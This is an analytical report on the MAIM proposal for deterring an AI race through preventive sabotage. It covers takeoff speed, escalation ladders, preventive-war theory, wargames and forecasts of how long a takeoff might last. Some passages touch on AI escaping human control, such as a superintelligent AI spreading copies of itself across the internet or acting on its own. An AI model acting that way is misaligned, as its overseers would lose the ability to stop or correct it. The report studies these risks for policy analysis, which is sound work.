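# Fast AI takeoff and the time to deliberate before sabotaging a rival

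## The sabotage proposal and the question of time

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed deterrence regime in which states respond to a rival's bid for sole dominance in artificial intelligence with preventive sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set it out in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their proposal drew several critical replies, and much of the disagreement is about time. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a lead it cannot close has to decide whether it still has time to check its intelligence, consult a legislature or demand to inspect the rival's data centres before attacking them.

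### From automated research to takeoff

Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term is stronger than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence remains hypothetical. In a 2023 survey cited in that paper, 2,778 experts gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade.

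The speed of the final stage of AI development matters more to the sabotage question than the date advanced AI arrives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine one AI system that does an AI researcher's job at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. The copies would do as many hours of work as a million human researchers, but not necessarily make a million times the progress, since experiments also need chips and time to run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for research that AI systems carry out without human researchers, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, distinguish this from present practice, in which AI only assists human researchers.

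An intelligence explosion is a recursion that speeds up enough to carry AI far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues describe other loops that could feed one. AI might improve the design and manufacturing capacity of AI chips, and each success would attract more investment. Takeoff is the period from the start of the recursion to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years, and forecasters disagree widely about which to expect.

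The start of recursion is harder to pinpoint than these definitions suggest. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis expects the speed-up that AI gives researchers to grow smoothly. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents arguably show the early stages of recursion already. A government may therefore be unable to identify the day a rival's recursion began, which is a problem for any policy that counts time from that day.

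### Who would attack, and how

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that presented the proposal to a general audience, named the likely parties. If Beijing reached the cusp of recursively improving AI first, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. If the United States got there first, the op-ed predicts a similar response from Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin. Russia has little chance of winning the race itself, so a saboteur need not be a close competitor. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its best models.

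Rivals have a motive for sabotage whatever the leader intends. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument, a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist. If it loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder and its allies. A promise of peaceful use addresses only the first danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise would reassure Russia, for example.

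Some researchers question whether superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that capabilities may advance without a sudden jump, that a rival could steal the leading model, and that hardened nuclear forces might still deter a state with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but add that the perceived threat alone may tempt foreign governments into preventive conflict. The timing of sabotage therefore depends as much on a government's beliefs about its rival as on the rival's actual capabilities.

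In the MAIM proposal, hostile acts form an escalation ladder that a state climbs one step at a time. The first step is espionage, to learn what the rival is doing and where. The second is covert sabotage, for instance tampering that quietly degrades a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Overt cyberattacks are third and physical attacks on data centres fourth. Broader hostilities are at the top, and may threaten targets unrelated to AI. A maiming attack is any act meant to disable or slow the rival's project, so espionage alone does not count.

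Escalating step by step takes time, because the target needs a chance to back down and, as Abecassis notes, an attacker unsure whether the milder methods work has to try them to find out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer this kind of deterrence to a race, but warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which they call dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default between rival states, stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough capacity to sabotage.

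### A threat that expires

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the comparison is misleading on timing. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and the threat is credible because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before the danger arrives, because it might be unable to act afterwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the policy research institute RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the older logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing practice.

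Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it is a defect, because they think critics should not hold MAIM to the standards of retaliatory deterrence. They argue that it does not need a force that survives attack, or even a victim who knows who did the damage, since the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. That is a fair answer on attribution, but it leaves the deadline in place. After a certain point, which this report calls the point of no return, sabotage can no longer stop the leading project from gaining a decisive advantage. A government that relies on sabotage must therefore act before its rival reaches that point, whereas one with a secure retaliatory force loses little by taking another day to establish who attacked it.

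Abecassis applies a related distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Most of the ladder is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Denial achieves nothing unless it succeeds in time. The top step is deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the state that acts, even if the act succeeds. Punishment could in principle come late, but the threat of it would do little to deter a state that no one can resist any longer.

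A pre-emptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is about to start, while a preventive strike aims to stop a future threat. Sabotaging a research project is preventive by these definitions, since a data centre full of AI researchers is not yet attacking anyone, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself uses the term "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja mostly write of preemption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They do so because they hold that a rival with sole access to superintelligence would be an imminent threat, and that pursuing such dominance can count as an act of war.

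Calling a maiming attack pre-emptive rather than preventive assumes that little time remains, and that has to be shown. A government that expects an attack within hours can hardly convene a legislature, though it usually can if it expects the attack next year. A very fast takeoff would shrink this practical difference, because a preventive strike with a deadline of days leaves about as little time to deliberate as a pre-emptive one.

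### Review, vote, inspection

A procedural brake is a required step that delays the use of force. The step has to be required because a leader who is only hesitating can decide to act at any moment.

One way to slow the decision is to have a second group of analysts review the evidence before anyone orders sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a surge towards superintelligence, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A review might catch that mistake. But a real surge would continue during the review, and Arnold stresses that danger as much as the danger of a false alarm.

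A vote requirement obliges the executive to obtain the consent of a legislature or council, or in a weaker form to consult it. Patell and Guest come closest to a worked-out proposal. They suggest that Congress scrutinise American first strikes more closely and tighten the rules on when a president must report covert action. They want to reassure rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy them, so their proposal would restrain the leader in the race and leave the frightened state behind it free to act. Their legal points still apply to that state. They warn that a statute written around lengthy combat by members of the armed forces could miss a brief strike with AI-derived weapons, and such a statute might also miss a cyberattack on a data centre.

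Before any attack, a state can demand that its rival open the suspect project to inspection. MAIM already provides a basis for such a demand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives a state leverage to demand transparency, including inspections, so that it need not rely on spying alone. Abecassis finds this argument circular because a state can make a credible threat only over a red line, an activity it has marked as a trigger for attack, and it cannot monitor that line without the access it hopes to extract. The objection is strong against inspection as a foundation for the whole regime, but weaker against a demand that follows a specific suspicion, when the state already has some evidence. In that case, a refusal is also informative. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that ignores demands for transparency, despite intermediate escalations, confirms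 its belligerent intentions and justifies "sober next steps".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, applies a similar idea to diplomacy in general. It allows narrowly targeted airstrikes, but only as a last resort after all diplomacy has failed. That sequence is possible only if there is time to try diplomacy first.

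### The sum

Whether a state can afford such steps depends on a subtraction:

**Slack = T − D − A**

T is the length of the takeoff up to the point of no return. That point could come before superintelligence arrives. Rendall and colleagues think an AI determined to escape control could be stopped only before it became superintelligent, because after that it could spread copies of itself through the internet. The point of no return could also come after superintelligence arrives, if the leader still had to turn its AI into working weapons. Mazarr expects many such advantages to take years to become tangible.

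D is the detection lag, the time from the start of the dangerous development to the rival's first well-founded judgement that it has started. A rumour does not end the lag, and D includes the analysis needed to reach that judgement. Only the additional check that a rule imposes afterwards counts as a brake, so that no analysis is counted twice in the sum.

A is the time an attack needs, from the order to the moment the damage takes effect. Preparation in peacetime shortens it, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that military cyber commands prepare such attacks as part of their ordinary work. Following the escalation ladder makes A longer. If a state tries covert sabotage, waits to see the result and only then moves to something harsher, A includes the time for all of those steps.

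A government can keep its brakes and still strike in time only if the delay they cause is no longer than the slack. If the law requires a review, a vote and an inspection demand in sequence, the delay is the sum of their durations; if they can run at the same time, it is the duration of the longest. When the slack is positive but shorter than the delay, the government must choose between deliberating and striking in time. When the slack is negative, an attack would come too late even without deliberation, so abolishing the brakes would gain nothing. The argument that there is no time for procedure therefore holds only if takeoff is fast enough to leave too little time for procedure but slow enough to leave time for detection and attack.

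The calculation makes an important simplification by treating an attack as something that either stops the project or fails. Abecassis expects sabotage mostly to cause delay. In the tabletop exercises he reports, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept advancing at a slower pace. Such a delay lengthens T, so a limited early attack could allow more time to deliberate before a more serious one, but the early attack would be based on weaker evidence.

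Governments would also have to estimate every term, and the published debate on MAIM is largely about two of them. Abecassis and Arnold fear that a recursion could happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections there would be plenty of time. Mazarr expects gradual progress with no single threshold, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could see the danger clearly, however fast or slow the progress. None of them proposes a vote or a fixed waiting period before a maiming attack, and the wider literature on MAIM seldom discusses either. The case for such brakes therefore has to draw on several separate literatures: forecasts of AI progress, the record of intelligence agencies in judging foreign weapons programmes, the law of war powers and covert action, and the practice of arms inspection.

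## Why a rival's approaching takeoff creates pressure to strike early

Political scientists studied attacks on rising rivals for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Their main explanation is that two states may both know that war is wasteful and still fail to settle, because one of them will soon be stronger and cannot bind itself not to use that strength later. This can happen even when neither government is reckless or mistaken.

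### A promise the stronger state cannot keep

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight, given that fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Some peaceful division of the stakes should leave both sides better off than a war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but nothing forces it to honour them once it is strong enough to demand better ones. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

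A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war today, p₂ its chance after it has grown stronger, and c the combined cost of war to both sides, as a share of what is at stake. The declining state does better to attack now if

**p₂ − p₁ > c**

Suppose the stakes are worth 100 points, war costs each side 10, and the rising state has a 50% chance of winning today but a 90% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 40 points to the declining state (50 minus 10). Next year the rising state could expect 80 points from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which leaves its rival 20 at most, so the declining state should attack now. If war cost each side 25 points, fighting now would be worth only 25 to the declining state, while a settlement next year could leave it as much as 35, so it would do better to wait.

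The rising state could try to avert war by making concessions before the shift in power. Fearon's model allows for this, but war can still follow even if the rising state concedes everything in dispute until then, because temporary concessions may not compensate the declining state for a permanent loss. The shorter the interval before the shift, the less these concessions are worth. An AI leader that expected to be dominant in three months could offer only three months of concessions.

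Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Speed is essential because, if the rising state in the example gained its 40 points over ten years, each year's shift of 4 points would be far less than the 20 points lost in a war, and the two states could renegotiate as they went along. A fast takeoff therefore gives the weaker state a reason to attack and also limits the time it has to do so.

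In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate, Delaney considers an unusual way a state that leads in AI might bind itself. The United States could give its AI systems rules that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. He expects American leaders to resist constraining themselves that much. China would also have to verify that the rules were in the model and that nobody could remove them. Ordinary promises are even weaker, because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the international pressure that normally makes governments keep their word.

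### Acting on suspicion

So far the declining state knows that the shift is coming. In practice it has only an estimate. If q is the probability that the shift will happen, the condition becomes

**q × (p₂ − p₁) > c**

In the first example, the declining state should attack once it considers the shift more likely than not. A larger shift or smaller losses from the attack would lower that threshold. If the rising state would become certain to win, and the two sides would lose only 10 points between them from a covert cyberattack, a one-in-five chance of the shift would be enough. This assumes that the attack works. If it had only an even chance of preventing the shift, the threshold would double to two in five.

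*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) presents a theory of war centred on uncertainty about whether a rival is arming. It points out that large, rapid power shifts usually come from a decision to invest in weapons, which a rival can try to deter. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. When the investment is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons only once it has them. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

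In Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. An effective threat deters most states that would otherwise have armed, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent. This complicates the case for MAIM, whose supporters want sabotage to be cheap and reliable because that makes the threat credible. In the model, the same reliability makes attacks on harmless projects more likely unless monitoring is also good.

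*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time. In its model, a state follows a rival's weapons programme through imperfect intelligence. It tolerates the programme while success seems far off, and attacks when it estimates that success is near. Holding back at first makes sense because many programmes stall without outside help. But a state that behaves this way leaves the decision until little time remains. If the same pattern held for AI, a government might watch a rival for years without feeling any need to deliberate, and then have only the last weeks to decide whether to strike.

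### Waiting or attacking

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the theory of preventive war to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that the mere pursuit of an AI breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They say the decisive advantage these rivals fear would overturn even the nuclear balance.

In his AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold describes a fearful government that receives information suggesting its rival is on the verge of a breakthrough. The government can wait for clearer information, or it can attack in the belief that retaliation and escalation would be less harmful than permanent domination by the rival. Arnold regards missing a threat as an existential harm, which favors attacking.

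However, a government should not count a missed threat as an infinite loss, because any rumour would then justify an attack, since even a tiny probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. An attack on a nuclear-armed state could also end in catastrophe, so attacking and waiting both carry a small chance of an enormous loss. To choose between them, the government has to estimate how likely the takeoff is, whether sabotage would stop it and how the rival would respond.

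Fear of a short window makes it harder to obtain those estimates. As a takeoff proceeds, evidence of it accumulates, but so does the danger that sabotage will come too late. A government can wait for proof if it expects to detect the takeoff before the window closes. If it expects the window to close first, it will conclude that proof can only arrive too late to act on. It then has a reason to respond to earlier signs of what the rival may soon be able to do, such as a large purchase of chips or the construction of an unusually big data centre.

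But acting on earlier signs also gives the government more time. Data centres take many months to build, so a state that treated construction as grounds to act could review its evidence and consult a legislature before the building had power. A short window is therefore a good reason not to wait for proof of recursive self-improvement, but a much weaker reason to skip deliberation before attacking its preconditions. However, a state that acts on early signs gives up certainty, since most large data centres will never host an intelligence explosion.

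In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published days after the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) saw no obvious threshold at which to attack. They expected each side to watch the other's AI development with near paranoia, and warned that each might easily misread it, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that an attack would achieve its purpose, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against an attempt to destroy a whole national AI industry. Sabotaging one training run would require hitting far fewer targets, provided the attacker knew which run mattered.

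A government that doubts it could decide in time may try to decide in advance. It could give its cyber commanders standing authority to attack when certain indicators appear, or allow software to start the sabotage without a human order. Arnold mentions in passing that sabotage plans might already be set to activate automatically. An automatic response is appealing because it could remain credible even if the takeoff took only hours.

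The Soviet Union reasoned similarly in the 1980s when it built Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a nuclear first strike killed the country's leaders. Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which have an unmistakable physical signature. Software for detecting an intelligence recursion would have to infer it from indirect signs like electricity use. If experts cannot agree on a threshold, engineers have no definite trigger to program, and an automated response would take irreversible action based on a doubtful judgement.

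### Strikes out of fear of being struck

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side strikes because it expects to be struck. The leading state reasons that if its rival believes the leader is close to superintelligence, the rival will attack and the leader will lose the race, so it considers attacking first. The rival can foresee this, which gives it a motive to strike sooner. Thomas Schelling analysed the same pattern in nuclear strategy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), calling it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

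The spiral occurs only if striking first gives the attacker some protection. In the nuclear case it might, because a first strike can destroy missiles that the other side would otherwise launch. But a maiming attack on a data centre does not disable the cyber units or missiles that could hit the attacker's own data centres a day later. If each side can still retaliate after being sabotaged, striking first gains little, and both projects end up damaged whichever side starts.

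The spiral becomes more dangerous if capable AI can remove the other side's means of attack. An AI system that found and repaired the weaknesses in its own country's networks could shut out foreign hackers within days. A government that relied on hidden access to those networks would have to use it before losing it. Mazarr recalls a related point from the RAND commentary, that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack altogether. Its leaders would have a strong reason to hurry through the vulnerable period or hide it. The threat of sabotage would then partly determine how long the takeoff lasts, and a policy of early attack could shorten the window it was designed to exploit.

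### What the loser would lose

This argument depends on p₂ − p₁ being large. A government might accept almost any risk to avoid losing the race if losing means subjugation, but few would risk war if it means years of slower growth and an inferior army.

The most serious doubt concerns nuclear weapons. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) argue that even very advanced AI would struggle to free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. The state would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces at once, cut the links through which leaders order a launch, or build defences to intercept the surviving missiles. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to track, and the defender can take countermeasures. The attacker would also need great confidence in a plan it could never fully rehearse. Delaney adds that states can disconnect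 their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that a plan to disable every warhead with small drones would probably leave dozens usable.

If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a government behind in AI has much less reason to attack. The leader could not conquer a country that could still destroy the leader's cities, so the loss from waiting would be smaller than the theory of preventive war requires. In the first numerical example, if surviving nuclear forces held the shift in power to 15 points, it would no longer exceed the 20-point loss from fighting. The leader's own nuclear weapons would also increase the loss from fighting, because the leader might treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on the country.

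Hendrycks and colleagues offer two answers. First, they suggest that AI could make the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, locate hardened mobile launchers, or produce missile defences that stop a retaliatory strike. Second, they describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader subdues rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure or with new kinds of drones. The second answer is harder for Winter-Levy and Lalwani to dismiss. The threat of nuclear retaliation is a convincing deterrent to invasion, but a government might hesitate to start a nuclear war over the gradual loss of its markets, networks and allies.

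Nuclear weapons also offer little protection if the leader loses control of its AI. They deter governments that fear for their cities and populations, and an AI system acting on its own might not have that fear. A state worried about such an accident, rather than conquest, could therefore still want to stop the project even if its own nuclear submarines were secure.

Hendrycks and Khoja hold that sole access to superintelligence is already an imminent threat, which is the closing-window argument in its purest form. A state that accepts this view need not wait to learn which weapons the AI will design before striking. But if turning superintelligence into working weapons takes years, as Mazarr expects, a government has time to find out what it is facing.

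Mazarr also expects superintelligence to affect different fields at different times. He thinks some fields, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for more intelligence to lead directly to results. If power shifts in many small steps as a result, Fearon and Powell's theory implies that neither side will reach a point where war is clearly better than bargaining.

Gradual change brings a different danger. Delaney notes that the leader could use salami tactics, expanding its computing capacity in steps too small to provoke an attack. A rival that let each step pass might eventually find that it had lost. Delaney also stresses that the size of the gap matters more than who arrives first. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, whether through China's own research or theft of American models, the United States never gains the lead that would make an attack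 worthwhile.

Leaders will act on their own forecasts, which may be wrong in either direction. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about the proposal, Frelinger speaks of "self-induced fears" that could destabilise relations between the United States and China. Most of the reports that Mazarr consulted suggest that Chinese experts do not yet share this expectation and instead see a gradual competition in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. A policy of openly threatening preventive sabotage could change their minds, because they could infer from it that Washington believes in a decisive moment.

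### Delaney's estimates

Delaney is one of the few people in the debate to give numbers. He examines the case where the United States leads and China considers sabotage, and divides the argument into three claims.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| Given that expectation, Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
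| Given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

He uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Chinese Communist Party loses power or that China ceases to be a great power. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM dynamics will slow AI development by six months or more. The estimate covers the whole sequence, including the American response, so it isn't the probability that China attacks.

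The first two claims are more relevant to the pressure to strike. Multiplied together, they give a 42% probability that China both fears disempowerment and carries out sabotage with a substantial effect. The chance of any attack must be higher, because Delaney's second claim leaves out attacks that fail or cause only a short delay. His figures don't measure how likely an attack is to be hasty, since China could carry out the whole sequence after a year of careful study.

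These are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney gives reasons for and against each. He notes that the third claim affects the second, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. He puts the attack itself at 60% because he finds the strategic logic strong but thinks a government might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to strike civilian AI projects in another great power's territory. An existing war, over Taiwan for instance, would make that less difficult.

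### Windows that states let pass

History gives some support to Delaney's caution. Richard Ned Lebow (1984), in *Windows of Opportunity*, asked whether states attack when they have a temporary military advantage. He wrote when American strategists worried about a "window of vulnerability" to Soviet missiles. Lebow found that leaders had often let favourable moments pass. He concluded that military advantage was a poor guide to whether a state would go to war, and that political aims and circumstances mattered more than strategists' calculations.

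The two nuclear examples that Hendrycks and colleagues use to show the temptation of preventive action also ended without an attack. In the first, Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States, the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, did not follow his advice. In the second, the United States debated in the early 1960s whether to cripple China's nuclear programme.

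William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) reconstructed that debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy saw a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and his officials examined options including sabotage and air strikes. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China, without success. Planning continued under President Johnson.

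On 15 September 1964, Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities. They preferred to let China test a bomb, but left open striking the facilities if war broke out for some other reason. They also wanted to explore the subject with Moscow again. Johnson agreed. China held its first nuclear test a month later, on 16 October.

A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly alter the balance of power in Asia, and that an attack would at best buy time. In terms of the inequality, the analysts judged the shift small and the chance of lasting success low. They had more than a year to reach that view, whereas officials who had to decide in an afternoon might have relied on the alarm of 1963.

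American restraint in 1964 shows that leaders can weigh a closing opportunity to strike against other considerations, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do so if they expected their state to become powerless. The United States had a vast nuclear arsenal and China had none, so the American government was choosing whether to accept a smaller margin of superiority. A government that believed its rival was about to acquire superintelligence would think it had far more to lose, including the nation's survival.

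Some governments have attacked a rival's nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear programme or considered doing so. They found such action more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign-policy interests diverged. All three conditions hold for the United States and China, if the Korean War counts as earlier fighting.

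However, none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, while most of the states likely to lead in AI, or to sabotage the leader, do. History therefore suggests that governments sometimes strike before they lose the chance when the target cannot respond with nuclear weapons, but it gives much less reason to expect a strike when the target can. Covert cyberattacks may be an exception, because the attacker can hope to avoid both blame and retaliation.

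### Models of the race

No state has yet had to choose whether to sabotage a rival over AI, so researchers study the choice using mathematical models and games with human players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by acting against the other, regardless of what the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Root finds that mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but that the players end up sabotaging each other.

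Root then makes the model more realistic by adding repeated rounds of play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. Each of these increases the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

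In many games, repetition makes cooperation possible because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* identifies a reason why this might fail in an AI race. In its model, each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. The states then interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period they can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. As they come to believe that AGI is near, they expect to have little time left to punish cheating, so verification becomes a weaker deterrent.

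Suppose a state gains 10 points by cheating on an agreement, then loses 2 points a month to punishment until AGI arrives. If it cheats a year before AGI, it loses 24 points and ends up worse off, but if it cheats four months before, it loses only 8 and comes out ahead. Two states might therefore keep an agreement for years and still have reason to break it shortly before AGI. RAND suggests that only measures affecting the world after AGI might still deter cheating at that stage. A state that distrusts its rival can foresee the breakdown, which gives it one more reason to prefer sabotage to a late agreement.

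Root and RAND derive these results from the gains and losses they assign to the players. A model that assumes the loser of the race is certain to be ruined produces more pre-emption than one that assumes nuclear deterrence survives. Such models can show which assumptions create pressure to attack, but not whether those assumptions are true.

### Crises played out by people

Games with human players test how people with relevant experience reason under uncertainty. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors in the AI race would resort to preventive action, such as cyberattacks or military force, to protect a lead or keep the other side from reaching AGI first. The designers want to learn how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect strategy and the willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition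 more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they cannot yet be used to estimate the probability of an attack.

In 2025, RAND ran a separate series of exercises called "Cyber Surprise". *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes how the players behaved. In six sessions, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the US cabinet members who advise the president in an emergency. The players learned that China had built an AI system that could find and repair weaknesses in software. The United States then began to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and the evidence pointed to Beijing but did not prove it was responsible.

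Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it vanished, and several described the situation in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. They were willing to risk retaliation because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Yet they had no reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do, and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. They also could not tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI outside its control, or a third party.

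This is the most direct evidence that experienced people feel the pressure Arnold describes and may act on it with poor information. It comes from a few sessions in which nobody faced real retaliation, and players in a game may accept risks that a president would refuse. The designers also wrote the closing window into the scenario by making American access disappear, so the players' response shows how officials might behave once they believe such a window exists. The sessions don't show how quickly a real window would close, because that depends on the speed of AI development, which the scenario fixed in advance.

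## How long a takeoff might last

Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They attribute to David Abecassis the contrasting view that a recursion could take days to weeks and leave rivals no time to respond.

Neither figure is well supported. Hendrycks and Khoja do not name their projections, and Abecassis's essay for MIRI contains no estimate in days or weeks. He writes only that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. The only duration in his essay is from Hendrycks, whom he quotes as saying that a recursion "would likely take months". Abecassis's own objection applies at either speed. He thinks that a state which waits for its rival to deploy automated researchers has waited as long as it possibly could, because the same AI that writes ordinary software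 might soon produce a decisive weapon.

The shortest figure in the debate is "minutes, hours, or days", which is how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a moderate takeoff as lasting months or years and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. Jason Ross Arnold quotes Bostrom in an AI Frontiers essay to ask whether MAIM's monitoring could cope with a fast takeoff, but he does not predict one.

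The takeoff durations given in the MAIM debate range from minutes to years, and none is based on a calculation. Economists and forecasters who study automated AI research have calculated how long a takeoff might last.

### What sets the pace

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A takeoff lasting months would therefore have to run mainly on existing chips.

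Those chips could support a great deal of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Several things could keep progress from rising in proportion to the number of researchers.

Discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In fields from agriculture to computer hardware, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. A million AI researchers would also duplicate some of each other's work.

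Experiments need computing power. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and programming and five for running an experiment on a cluster of chips. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project still takes just over five days, so research is slightly less than twice as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

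It is unclear whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a decade of data from four AI companies, and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, labour could substitute for computing power. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, it could not, and a software-driven explosion would stall. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at large scale, and AI researchers might become better at making such predictions.

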